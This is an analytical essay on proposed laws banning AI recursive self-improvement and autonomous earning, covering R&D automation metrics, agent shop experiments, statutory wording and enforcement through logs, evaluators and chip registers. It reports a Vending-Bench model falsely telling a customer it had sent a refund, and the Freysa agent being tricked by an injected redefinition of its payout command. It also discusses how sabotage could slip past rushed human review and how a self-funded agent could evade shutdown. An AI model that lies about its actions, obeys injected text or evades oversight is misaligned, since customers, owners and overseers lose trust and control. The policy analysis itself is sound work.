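Anthropic has since published a more systematic measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that runs from 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but none that Anthropic measured was at level 5.

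To calculate the index, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it.

A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the index, and a separate copy might make the same mistake. Anthropic could check for this by asking people who did the tasks to rate a random sample without seeing Claude's scores. The change since February is probably more reliable than the level, because a constant bias would affect both months. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it advances. If Claude led every easy task but engineers still spent months on one hard one, the index could be high while progress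 was slow.

Anthropic's figures on supervision may matter more to legislators. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any given time. Software checks each action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in a month. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. The engineers who gave the agents their tasks may also look at the results. But a law requiring a person to approve every action would immediately force Anthropic to change how it works, even though it has not reached full recursive self-improvement.

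OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its research staff worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

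The 3.1 figure counts hours regardless of results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea adds as much to it as one that spends them making a discovery. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's more useful finding is that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figures leave out tasks where it was unsure.

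Researchers at OpenAI ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since its records began in January 2025. But the company also had far more computing power by then, so AI agents were not the only cause. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that choose what to publish. Toner and colleagues call such releases "patchy", which is one reason some legislators want a federal body to do the measuring.

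### What agents discover by themselves

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, to test whether agents make discoveries that people wouldn't have. Counting tasks and hours can't show this. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, according to The Decoder. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each further 1 per cent improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

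METR then gave six AI models a version that people had already optimised heavily and let each spend up to $10,000. METR estimated that people could achieve a speedup of about 4 per cent for that amount. The agents made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but frontier companies have also found many of theirs. The cost of human work is very uncertain, and agents may do better on a problem that fewer people have studied.

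Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it picks a lot of fruit quickly and then has little left to pick. A company that estimated the first year's harvest from the robot's first morning would expect far too much. But if each new model can reach a higher branch, every release brings a new supply of apples.

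AI systems appear to be getting better at AI research. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions during AI research with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better than the people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Recent models also tend to beat people who get between 8 and 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they still do badly at complicated debugging. Chen and colleagues' work on repairing faulty models fits this pattern, since the agents had a clear score to improve.

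METR also spent August to October inside Anthropic, with access to staff, internal data and the test scores of unreleased models. Globaia, an educational organisation, summarises the result as roughly a doubling of the pace of progress on well-specified tasks. If that is right, the effect is large, and the result is much better evidence than a staff survey. But these are the tasks on which AI should be easiest to improve. Models could get much better at code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, without improving as much at running a company or judging which research is worth doing.

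### Shops with simulated money

There is less evidence on earning, and it is older. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate the machine, and has to find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices. None of these tasks is hard, but the agent has to keep doing them sensibly for months of simulated time.

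Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, ended its five runs with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory. A human volunteer who tried it once finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Agents lost track of orders or acted as if deliveries had arrived when they hadn't, and some never recovered. In one run, the model treated the business as closed and tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

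Later models did much better. In Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and also starts with $500, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. The model was told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it falsely told a customer that it had sent a refund. A real shop could lose its payment account for doing this.

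An agent that has to support itself needs reliability more than a high average profit. If the shop agent has a 1 per cent chance each day of making a mistake that ruins the business, its chance of lasting a year is less than 3 per cent. If the daily risk is 0.1 per cent, that chance rises to 69 per cent. An abandoned agent also has no owner to lend it money after a bad week.

### Shops with real money

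In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop's funds fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

Most of the mistakes were commercial. The agent turned down an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For a while, it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

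The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Newer models had better tools for tracking stock and costs, and the business mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. But a similar machine at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 after journalists persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation. Most customers don't try to trick a shop, but an online shop would certainly attract some who do.

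These shops used models that are now well behind the frontier, so their losses are weak evidence of what an agent could earn today. The agents made the trading decisions, but people owned the money, did the physical work and could stop the experiment at any time, so the shops also weren't cases of autonomous earning.

### Money that an agent controls

Cryptocurrency, which a program can hold without a bank, provides better examples of an agent with real control over money. In November 2024, the creators of an AI agent called Freysa gave it a prize fund and told it never to pay the money out. People paid a fee for each message they sent to try to make it release the money, and most of the fees went into the fund. On the 482nd attempt, somebody got the agent to pay out about $47,000 by telling it that its command for releasing money was for receiving it.

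Freysa transferred real money without anyone reviewing its decision first. But the agent was guarding a prize rather than running a business. Its creators had designed the game that brought in the fees, and the agent had no use for the money.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey created, came closer to having its own money. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024, and its holdings rose above $1 million after the chatbot promoted a new cryptocurrency online. But Ayrey kept control of the wallet, so this was mostly a person managing money that an AI system had attracted.

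| Case | Was the money real? | Who controlled it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | No | The agent, within a simulation |
| Project Vend | Yes | The agent traded; people could take over |
| Truth Terminal | Yes | Its creator |
| Freysa | Yes | The agent, under rules its creators had set |

There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI agent earning enough to pay for its own computers over a long period without somebody managing its money. Such a case would be hard to spot, since a profitable agent using its owner's account would look like any other small business.

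A ban on autonomous earning would therefore come before the practice had become common or profitable. Few businesses depend on agents that keep their own profits, so a ban would disrupt little commerce, but it would also be harder to justify by pointing to harm already done. The Freysa case suggests that giving an agent control of money was already easy in 2024. If agents have failed to keep businesses going mainly because they are unreliable, self-funding agents could appear soon after models improve, without any change in the law or the banking system.

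## Can a statute say exactly what is forbidden?

Legislators who want to act before AI agents can support themselves must describe something that hardly exists yet. Self-improvement has the opposite problem, because software that gets better at its job is already common. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, defines AI to include any artificial system that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to datasets". A ban on every system that improves its own performance could cover a spam filter, so a workable ban needs a narrower test.

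### The wording of the proposals

The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act have described superintelligence in two ways. An earlier summary from Sanders and Casar covered any system that shows, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". In their announcement of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate reprinted, the system must exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity. Suppose a model equals human experts in 60 fields out of 100, beats them in 30 and does worse in 10. The earlier wording probably covers it, but the later wording doesn't. Neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or the best in the field.

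The bill's pause on advanced systems instead uses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the head of the new AI department would adjust every year, according to The Standard.

The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason, quoting the text, reports that the bill lists six of these, which "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. On this reading, the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six. The sponsors' section-by-section summary, however, described one of them, a system's ability to modify its own functions, as a warning sign.

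The scope of Representative Khanna's planned bill is less clear. Stan relied on a summary, which says the ban covers models that, on their own, recursively self-improve or change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* words that condition as "without human input". According to IANS, Khanna told NBC he meant AI that "can train itself". But the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) quotes him on AI that can "improve itself and exceed human capability". A system that trained itself but remained less capable than people would meet only the description he gave NBC.

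The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. It covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The bill that Alex Sobel introduced in September defines it in almost the same words, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, though other clauses may have changed.

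The British draft also makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, to pursue "automated AI research and development". This means enabling AI systems to do AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage".

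Of the four proposals, only the British one clearly deals with money. The draft treats "financial resource acquisition capability" as a precursor skill, meaning the ability to independently obtain or control enough money to acquire infrastructure, services, staff or other resources. Training a system to become materially better at this counts as helping to develop superintelligence, which also carries a possible life sentence. Owning a system with this ability isn't in itself a crime.

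Dario Amodei's waiting period has no statutory text yet, so it is unclear what would count as a model with significantly greater capabilities, or as the "full recursive self-improvement" he wants to prevent.

### Seven hard cases

The table shows how each proposal would probably apply and which words could change the answer. Training settings include how much the software adjusts a model's weights after each batch of text. Entries in the Sanders–Casar column apply the ban on precursor characteristics unless they mention the pause.

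| Case | Sanders–Casar | Khanna | British draft | Amodei's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program tunes a model's training settings | Unclear: "automate" | No, if people run the training | No, if a person approved the search first | No |
| An agent edits its own notes or instructions | Unclear: "modify" its functions | Only if it changes "core objectives" | Probably not: "substantial extent" | No |
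| A model writes most of a company's code; people review it | Probably: "greatly accelerate" | No, if review is "human input" | Unclear: "approved" | Only while the model is new |
| A model makes training data for its successor | Probably: "automate" | Unclear: "recursively" | Probably, unless a person approved the method | Only while the model is new |
| A system keeps learning in use | Yes during the pause, if it is large enough | Unclear: "train itself" | Unclear: "material stage" | No, unless an update counts as a new model |
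| A trading program reinvests a fund's profits | Apparently not | No | Training it to earn more might be a crime: "independently" | No |
| An agent pays for its own computing from its own wallet | Apparently not | Unclear: "shutdown controls" | Training it to earn more might be a crime | No |

A program that tries 200 combinations of training settings and keeps the best one automates a small part of AI research. Engineers have used such programs for years. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban them if "automate" means automating any part of AI research, but if it means automating all of it, the word might not apply to any existing system.

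The shop agent could write itself a note that blue mugs sell best in December, which would change what it did next year without changing its weights. If it also replaced "maximise this year's profit" with "keep the shop open", perhaps in the same text file, it would have changed a core objective. Under Khanna's plan, a court might have to decide which lines of the file were core objectives.

Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, but that was only one round. A company could argue that one round never counts, because "recursively" suggests a process that repeats. A regulator that accepted this argument could never act before the second round.

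The developer of a system that keeps learning might approve the learning method once and let the system change itself every night for a year. If the whole year counts as one "material stage", that single approval covers every change.

The British definition of earning is broad. Almost any profit is enough to buy some service, and a system can earn "independently" even if people supply its money and carry out its instructions. A trading program that chose a fund's investments might therefore qualify, though one that only followed fixed rules wouldn't count as AI under the draft.

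If an owner tried to stop an agent by no longer paying its bills, an agent with its own wallet could keep running by paying them itself. Under Khanna's plan, a court might call this a change to the agent's shutdown controls, or it might apply that phrase only to an off switch that engineers had built in.

### When approval becomes a formality

"Human approval" may be the hardest term to define. Suppose a frontier model proposes 2,400 changes a day to its successor's training code, and one engineer must approve each one. In an eight-hour day, she has 12 seconds per change. If it takes ten minutes to read a change properly, she can read 48, or 2 per cent. She may approve the rest because the model's summaries sound sensible, and the company's records will still show that a human approved every change.

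If she picked those 48 at random, she would probably notice a common flaw but not a rare one. If 5 per cent of the changes had the same flaw, she would have about a 91 per cent chance of reading at least one flawed change, but if a single change sabotaged the successor, she would have a 2 per cent chance of reading it.

The phrase "without human input" doesn't solve this problem, because clicking "approve" is input. The British draft partly solves it by treating a system as having a skill independently when human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", but those words apply only to the precursor skills, such as hacking and making money. The definition of automated research requires only that a person "specified or approved" each stage, which might allow the engineer's 12-second approvals. A judge could rule that approval requires some thought, but a defendant facing life in prison would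 argue for the literal meaning.

A stricter law could limit the number of changes one person may approve in a day. With a limit of 48, the company would need 50 reviewers. The law could also require reviewers to explain what a change does and what could go wrong, without relying on the model's summary. For reviewers to have real power to refuse, a refusal would have to stop the change, and the company couldn't pay them according to how many changes they approve.

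Even a patient reviewer may miss things. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to real scans, and a regulator could similarly test the engineer by adding faulty changes to her queue, then removing them before they did any harm. Her approval would be a meaningful check if she caught 18 out of 20, but if she caught only three, the law could treat the step as autonomous whatever the records showed.

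Fifty reviewers would be expensive, so companies would prefer to approve larger steps less often. The British draft allows this because it requires approval for each stage rather than each change. One careful decision about a month-long experiment may be better than thousands of hurried ones, but during that month the model could make hundreds of choices the engineer never considered.

Legislators could require people to approve each change to whatever scores or rewards the successor model, since a flaw there can affect much of what it learns. They could let people approve routine bug fixes in batches. Somebody would still have to decide which changes were routine, and it shouldn't be the model.

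### Does the American ban cover AI already in use?

Reason argued in November, citing the sponsors' own words, that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban AI that companies already have. The bill forbids anyone to possess a system with the capacity to automate AI research. In their September announcement, the sponsors claimed that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that claim is right, the leading companies would break the law just by keeping their current models. The sponsors also said that current models have circumvented restrictions to hack into computers, another ability covered by the bill's ban.

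"Greatly accelerate" leaves more room for argument. METR attributed most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks to the use of AI in research. If AI caused just over half of the increase, it raised the pace by a little over 50 per cent. Jurors could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as "greatly". But Reason points out that a system that automates research would fall under the ban however little it accelerated the work.

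The sponsors could reply that a press release is less precise than a statute. In the same announcement, Casar spoke of AI developing new AI "instead of humans", so a court might take "automate" to mean replacing researchers. Current models don't replace them, since even OpenAI's agents need people to step in on many longer tasks.

They could also reply that the bill should cover some current models because those models are already dangerous. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after changing it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also concludes that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But a model's ability to do AI research comes largely from its ability to write code and reason about experiments. Removing the research ability without damaging the other two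 could be very difficult.

The two replies are hard to reconcile. If "automate" means replacing researchers altogether, the provision does little about today's models, but if it includes what those models already do, it covers a lot of ordinary software work. I think Reason is right that the wording is too broad, though the sponsors could fix it by banning AI research that no person has meaningfully approved.

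Casar's proposed "skinny bill" would give him a chance to do so. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that Congress can't allow recursive self-improvement to go "unabated" until people have better control, according to a transcript that Reason links to. But when asked how a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.

### Fair notice in criminal law

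The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires Congress to write criminal laws clearly enough that ordinary people can tell what they forbid and officials can't enforce them arbitrarily. Courts can refuse to enforce a law that fails this test by declaring it "void for vagueness." In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people stopped on the street to show "credible and reliable" identification, because it left the police to decide what was good enough.

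A closer comparison is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Supreme Court struck down part of a law that gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. But the Court didn't object to laws that ask juries whether somebody's actual conduct created a substantial risk.

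The phrase "could lead to" resembles the wording the Court rejected, because a jury would have to imagine how superintelligence, a technology that doesn't exist, might come about. The list of six characteristics helps a lot if no others count, since engineers can read it. If the six are only examples, a prosecutor could add a seventh after an engineer had built the system.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses, because a company can study the rules and ask the regulator what they mean. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a licensing rule for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It also said that a vague law is less unfair if it punishes only people who know what they are doing. However, the Court was less tolerant of vagueness in laws with criminal penalties than in those with civil ones,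 and the Sanders–Casar bill allows sentences of up to 20 years.

Reason also objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. People are generally reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk without good reason. That standard is hard to apply to an engineer who can't tell what "greatly accelerate" means. But if the law required intent, a company could protect itself by never testing what its models could do. Tom's Guide reports that the prison sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers and to people with no company affiliation, so apparently not every employee who fixed a bug would risk prison.

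The British draft is harsher because a court must presume that a company created a substantial risk if its work materially improved a precursor skill, such as earning money. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company failed to consider the risk properly, or took it when a reasonable person wouldn't have. British courts can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which also requires clear criminal laws, but they can't strike it down for vagueness.

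Licensing avoids much of the difficulty. Khanna's bill would punish people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system, according to Stan. A company knows whether it has a licence, so an engineer wouldn't risk prison by guessing wrong about what the law forbids. The regulator would still have to decide which systems deserved one.

### Activity, capability or computing power

Computing power is the clearest basis for a definition. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 such chips will reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, and an engineer can work this out before training starts. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold at more than 10²⁶, according to the unofficial summary on Congress Docket. The same chips could run for more than nine months before reaching that threshold.

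But a count of operations doesn't identify self-improvement. Engineers could exceed the threshold while doing all the work themselves, and a small model could redesign itself repeatedly without reaching it. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need about 10²⁴ in two years. The Sanders–Casar bill accounts for this with yearly adjustments. Under S. 2938, Congress would have to approve a new definition, which is slower but keeps one official from deciding alone who must obey the law.

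Definitions based on capability come closer to what people fear, but a developer may not know what a system can do until after building it, and no company can safely test whether its model could defeat an army. A single word can also change what a definition covers. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because of the "and", a system that could do the first two but not the third wouldn't count.

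Regulators can make such a definition more predictable with tests. The British draft lets a minister set thresholds for improvement in a precursor skill, but the results are only evidence, not conclusive proof, so a company could stay below every threshold and still face prosecution. Parliament could make passing the tests a complete defence, but companies would then have a reason to train their models to pass. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is considering narrower measures against national security risks. Lawmakers would face the same choice in drafting those.

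A definition based on activity gives engineers a clearer idea of what to avoid, and a court can examine what they did. But harmless projects can involve the same activity as dangerous ones. Conitzer had an AI system train a tiny language model and then try to improve it. Under ControlAI's draft, doing this in Britain might be a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment.

Combining these methods would make more sense. A law could forbid using an AI system to choose or change how a model above 10²⁵ operations is built or trained, unless a qualified person approved the step first. That person would need enough time to understand the step and the power to refuse it. Conitzer's experiment would be legal, and so would automatic tuning if an engineer had approved the search. A company whose model wrote most of its successor's code would have to show that the review was real. The regulator could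 use capability tests to decide when to lower the 10²⁵ threshold.

A ban on autonomous earning would need a separate definition, and a definition based on income would cover too many ordinary trading programs. Legislators could instead forbid an agent to pay for its own computing or hire people without its principal's approval. A trading fund could then keep reinvesting its clients' profits, but an agent with its own wallet would need permission to pay its computing bills.

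## How a ban on self-improvement could be checked and enforced

A law might require a qualified person to approve each change that an AI system makes to a frontier model's training. To enforce it, an inspector would have to work out what happened inside a private company, perhaps months later. Suppose an engineer's account launched a trial run on 512 chips at 3:12 a.m., and the successor model now uses the resulting method. The inspector would have to determine whether the engineer launched the run herself or an AI agent used her login.

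### What an inspector would need to see

| Question | Usual record | Who could falsify it | What might expose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the run? | The log of the software that assigns jobs to chips | An administrator, or anyone with the engineer's login | Door records, the agent's own log, an interview |
| Who wrote and approved the code? | The code archive, which names an author and an approver for each change | An engineer who submits a model's code as her own, or approves it unread | The model's saved sessions, approvals that took seconds |
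| How did the company use its computing time? | Job logs, cloud bills, electricity meters | A manager who labels capability research as safety work | Repeating a sample of jobs, bills that don't match the logs |
| Which model did the work? | The log of requests to each model | An administrator who renames a model | A digital fingerprint of the weights |

Engineers already keep most of these records because they need them to find bugs. The company controls nearly all of them, but a false entry in one has to match the others to escape notice. Someone who deleted the 3.12 run from the job log would still have to explain why 512 chips drew roughly 700 kilowatts that night.

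A digital fingerprint makes tampering with a company's logs easier to catch. It is a short number calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different number. If a company sent a regulator the fingerprint of its logs every hour, the regulator would learn nothing about their contents but could tell in December whether anyone had edited March's entries. The regulator couldn't tell whether the entries were true when the company made them.

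Fingerprints would also identify which model did the work. METR's public report on Anthropic in November called three unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic supplied these codenames and used different ones internally, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Codenames are fine for a public report, but an inspector would need to know that "Model 3" meant the same model from one day to the next.

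The inspector can also repeat part of a training run. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, so she can load one copy, train it on the data the company says came next, and check whether the result very closely matches the next copy. If the company divided a run into 1,000 stretches and falsified the records for 50 of them, repeating 60 at random would catch at least one false record about 95 per cent of the time and use 6 per cent of the run's computing. If the company falsified the record for only one stretch, she would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it.

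None of this shows that the engineer understood what she approved. An inspector would need to do something like plant faults in the changes she reviews and see whether she catches them, much as airports test screeners with fake weapons.

Still, it is easier to inspect what people did than to predict what a model will do. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings beyond those tested. A ban on an activity avoids some of that difficulty, provided inspectors can enter the building where the work is done.

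### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei thinks embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the company can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information.

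Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture leaves a serious gap in enforcing a ban. A model's architecture is the arrangement of calculations that use its weights, and redesigning it is one way to build a better successor. METR's staff could see that an agent had run an experiment and still not know what it had redesigned.

METR's November report came from an earlier arrangement than the embedded scheme, but it shows what inside access can reveal. Its researchers concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had also published an estimate, with its Haiku 5.5 model, that progress had sped up 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because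 it included unreleased models, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. A regulator relying on published figures would therefore have underestimated the acceleration.

Readers can't check METR's conclusion properly, though. According to Infobae, METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

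He has a point, and evaluators can leak secrets without meaning to. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. But the objection applies only to publishing the evidence, not to showing it to inspectors. Tax inspectors already read confidential accounts under a legal duty to keep them secret, and a law could give AI inspectors the full evidence on the same terms.

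OpenAI has granted less access. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a limited investigation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on the tasks it attempts. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the work but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. The assessors can't read Slack, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

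Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The restriction is a reasonable precaution against gossip but a bad rule for enforcing a ban, because an employee's account may be the only evidence that a colleague approved code without reading it.

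The companies also choose their evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one proposal during negotiations would have had a company's staff watch the evaluators as they worked. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for evaluations by Accenture's AI business, Faculty, although Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. More than 100 researchers signed a letter in September saying that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A statute that charged each company a fee and let the regulator pick the evaluator would solve most of this problem.

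### Audits and whistleblowers

Auditors visit a company periodically instead of working there every day. An audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 would help enforce a ban only if it required auditors to trace individual changes to the people who approved them. Auditors who only compared a company's conduct with its own safety policy would not flag models approving each other's code if the policy allowed it.

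California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy this law while keeping a separate policy "for real", and doesn't know how a law could specify a risk report that a leading company would find hard to game.

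Outside review can improve what a company publishes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about its February risk report, which relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR then expected the company to revise the public version. But Anthropic's participation was voluntary, and Representative Whitesides's monitoring bill would also depend on companies agreeing to be tested.

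Employees can reveal facts missing from the records, such as that a manager told everyone to approve changes within a minute, or that a "safety" project was really meant to raise coding scores. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an ordinary training engineer might not qualify. A statutory ban would help such an engineer, because California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who tell a government agency about a suspected breach of any state or federal statute.

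That protection doesn't clearly cover disclosures to a private evaluator. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A statute could treat a licensed evaluator as a government agency for this purpose, so that engineers wouldn't have to guess whether answering a question could get them fired.

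Legislators could also offer rewards for reporting violations. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. An engineer with valuable shares in her employer has a strong financial reason to stay silent, and a reward of that size might outweigh it.

### Registers of chips and data centres

A company could hide a project from its evaluators by running it somewhere else. To prevent this, a government could keep a register of advanced chips, recording each sale, move and disposal. Inspectors would compare the manufacturer's sales with buyers' lists of the chips they hold, and visit a sample of sites. If a company bought 50,000 chips and its data centres held 46,000, it would have to explain the difference.

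A register works best for chips that haven't been hidden yet. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills that Amodei asks Congress to pass in his November essay, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. One method is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through fibre-optic cable in a millisecond and have to go both ways, so a chip that responds within five milliseconds can't be more than about 500 kilometres away by cable. This would detect a chip that had been moved from Singapore to Shanghai, but it wouldn't show what a properly registered chip was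 being used for.

### What a computing threshold would catch

The Sanders–Casar bill's pause starts at 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so reaching the threshold takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 2,900 chips running for 100 days. At $2 an hour per chip, this would cost about $14 million.

A run of that size leaves traces in purchase records and cloud bills, but it may not be visible from the air. 2,900 chips need about four megawatts including cooling, or 1 per cent of the power of a 400-megawatt data centre. A company could also rent 290 chips from each of ten providers. Linking distant chips would slow the training, but to detect it a regulator would have to add up a model's computing across every site, not just look for large clusters. The 140,000 chips in Grunewald and Fist's median estimate could together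 reach 10²⁵ operations in about two days.

Experiments that improve algorithms can be far smaller. In Chen and colleagues' research on repairing faulty models, each trial used one chip for about half an hour, or roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. A company could run about 14 million such trials before their total reached the threshold. Some discoveries need larger tests, because a method that works in a tiny model may fail in a big one. But a test of 10²³ operations takes only 290 chips for ten days, which any frontier company could fit in alongside its ordinary work.

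The threshold will also catch less each year if algorithms keep improving. The table shows how many chips, running for 100 days, it would take to match a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today. It uses the two estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier and assumes that chips get no faster.

| Years from now | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
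| 0 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| 1 | 970 | 290 |
| 2 | 320 | 29 |
| 3 | 110 | 3 |

A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would be inspecting university laboratories within three years in the scenario in the middle column, and people's offices in the one on the right.

METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that this limitation already matters. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that the company's faster progress didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Officials who tracked only the growth in training runs would have seen no reason for the pace to double.

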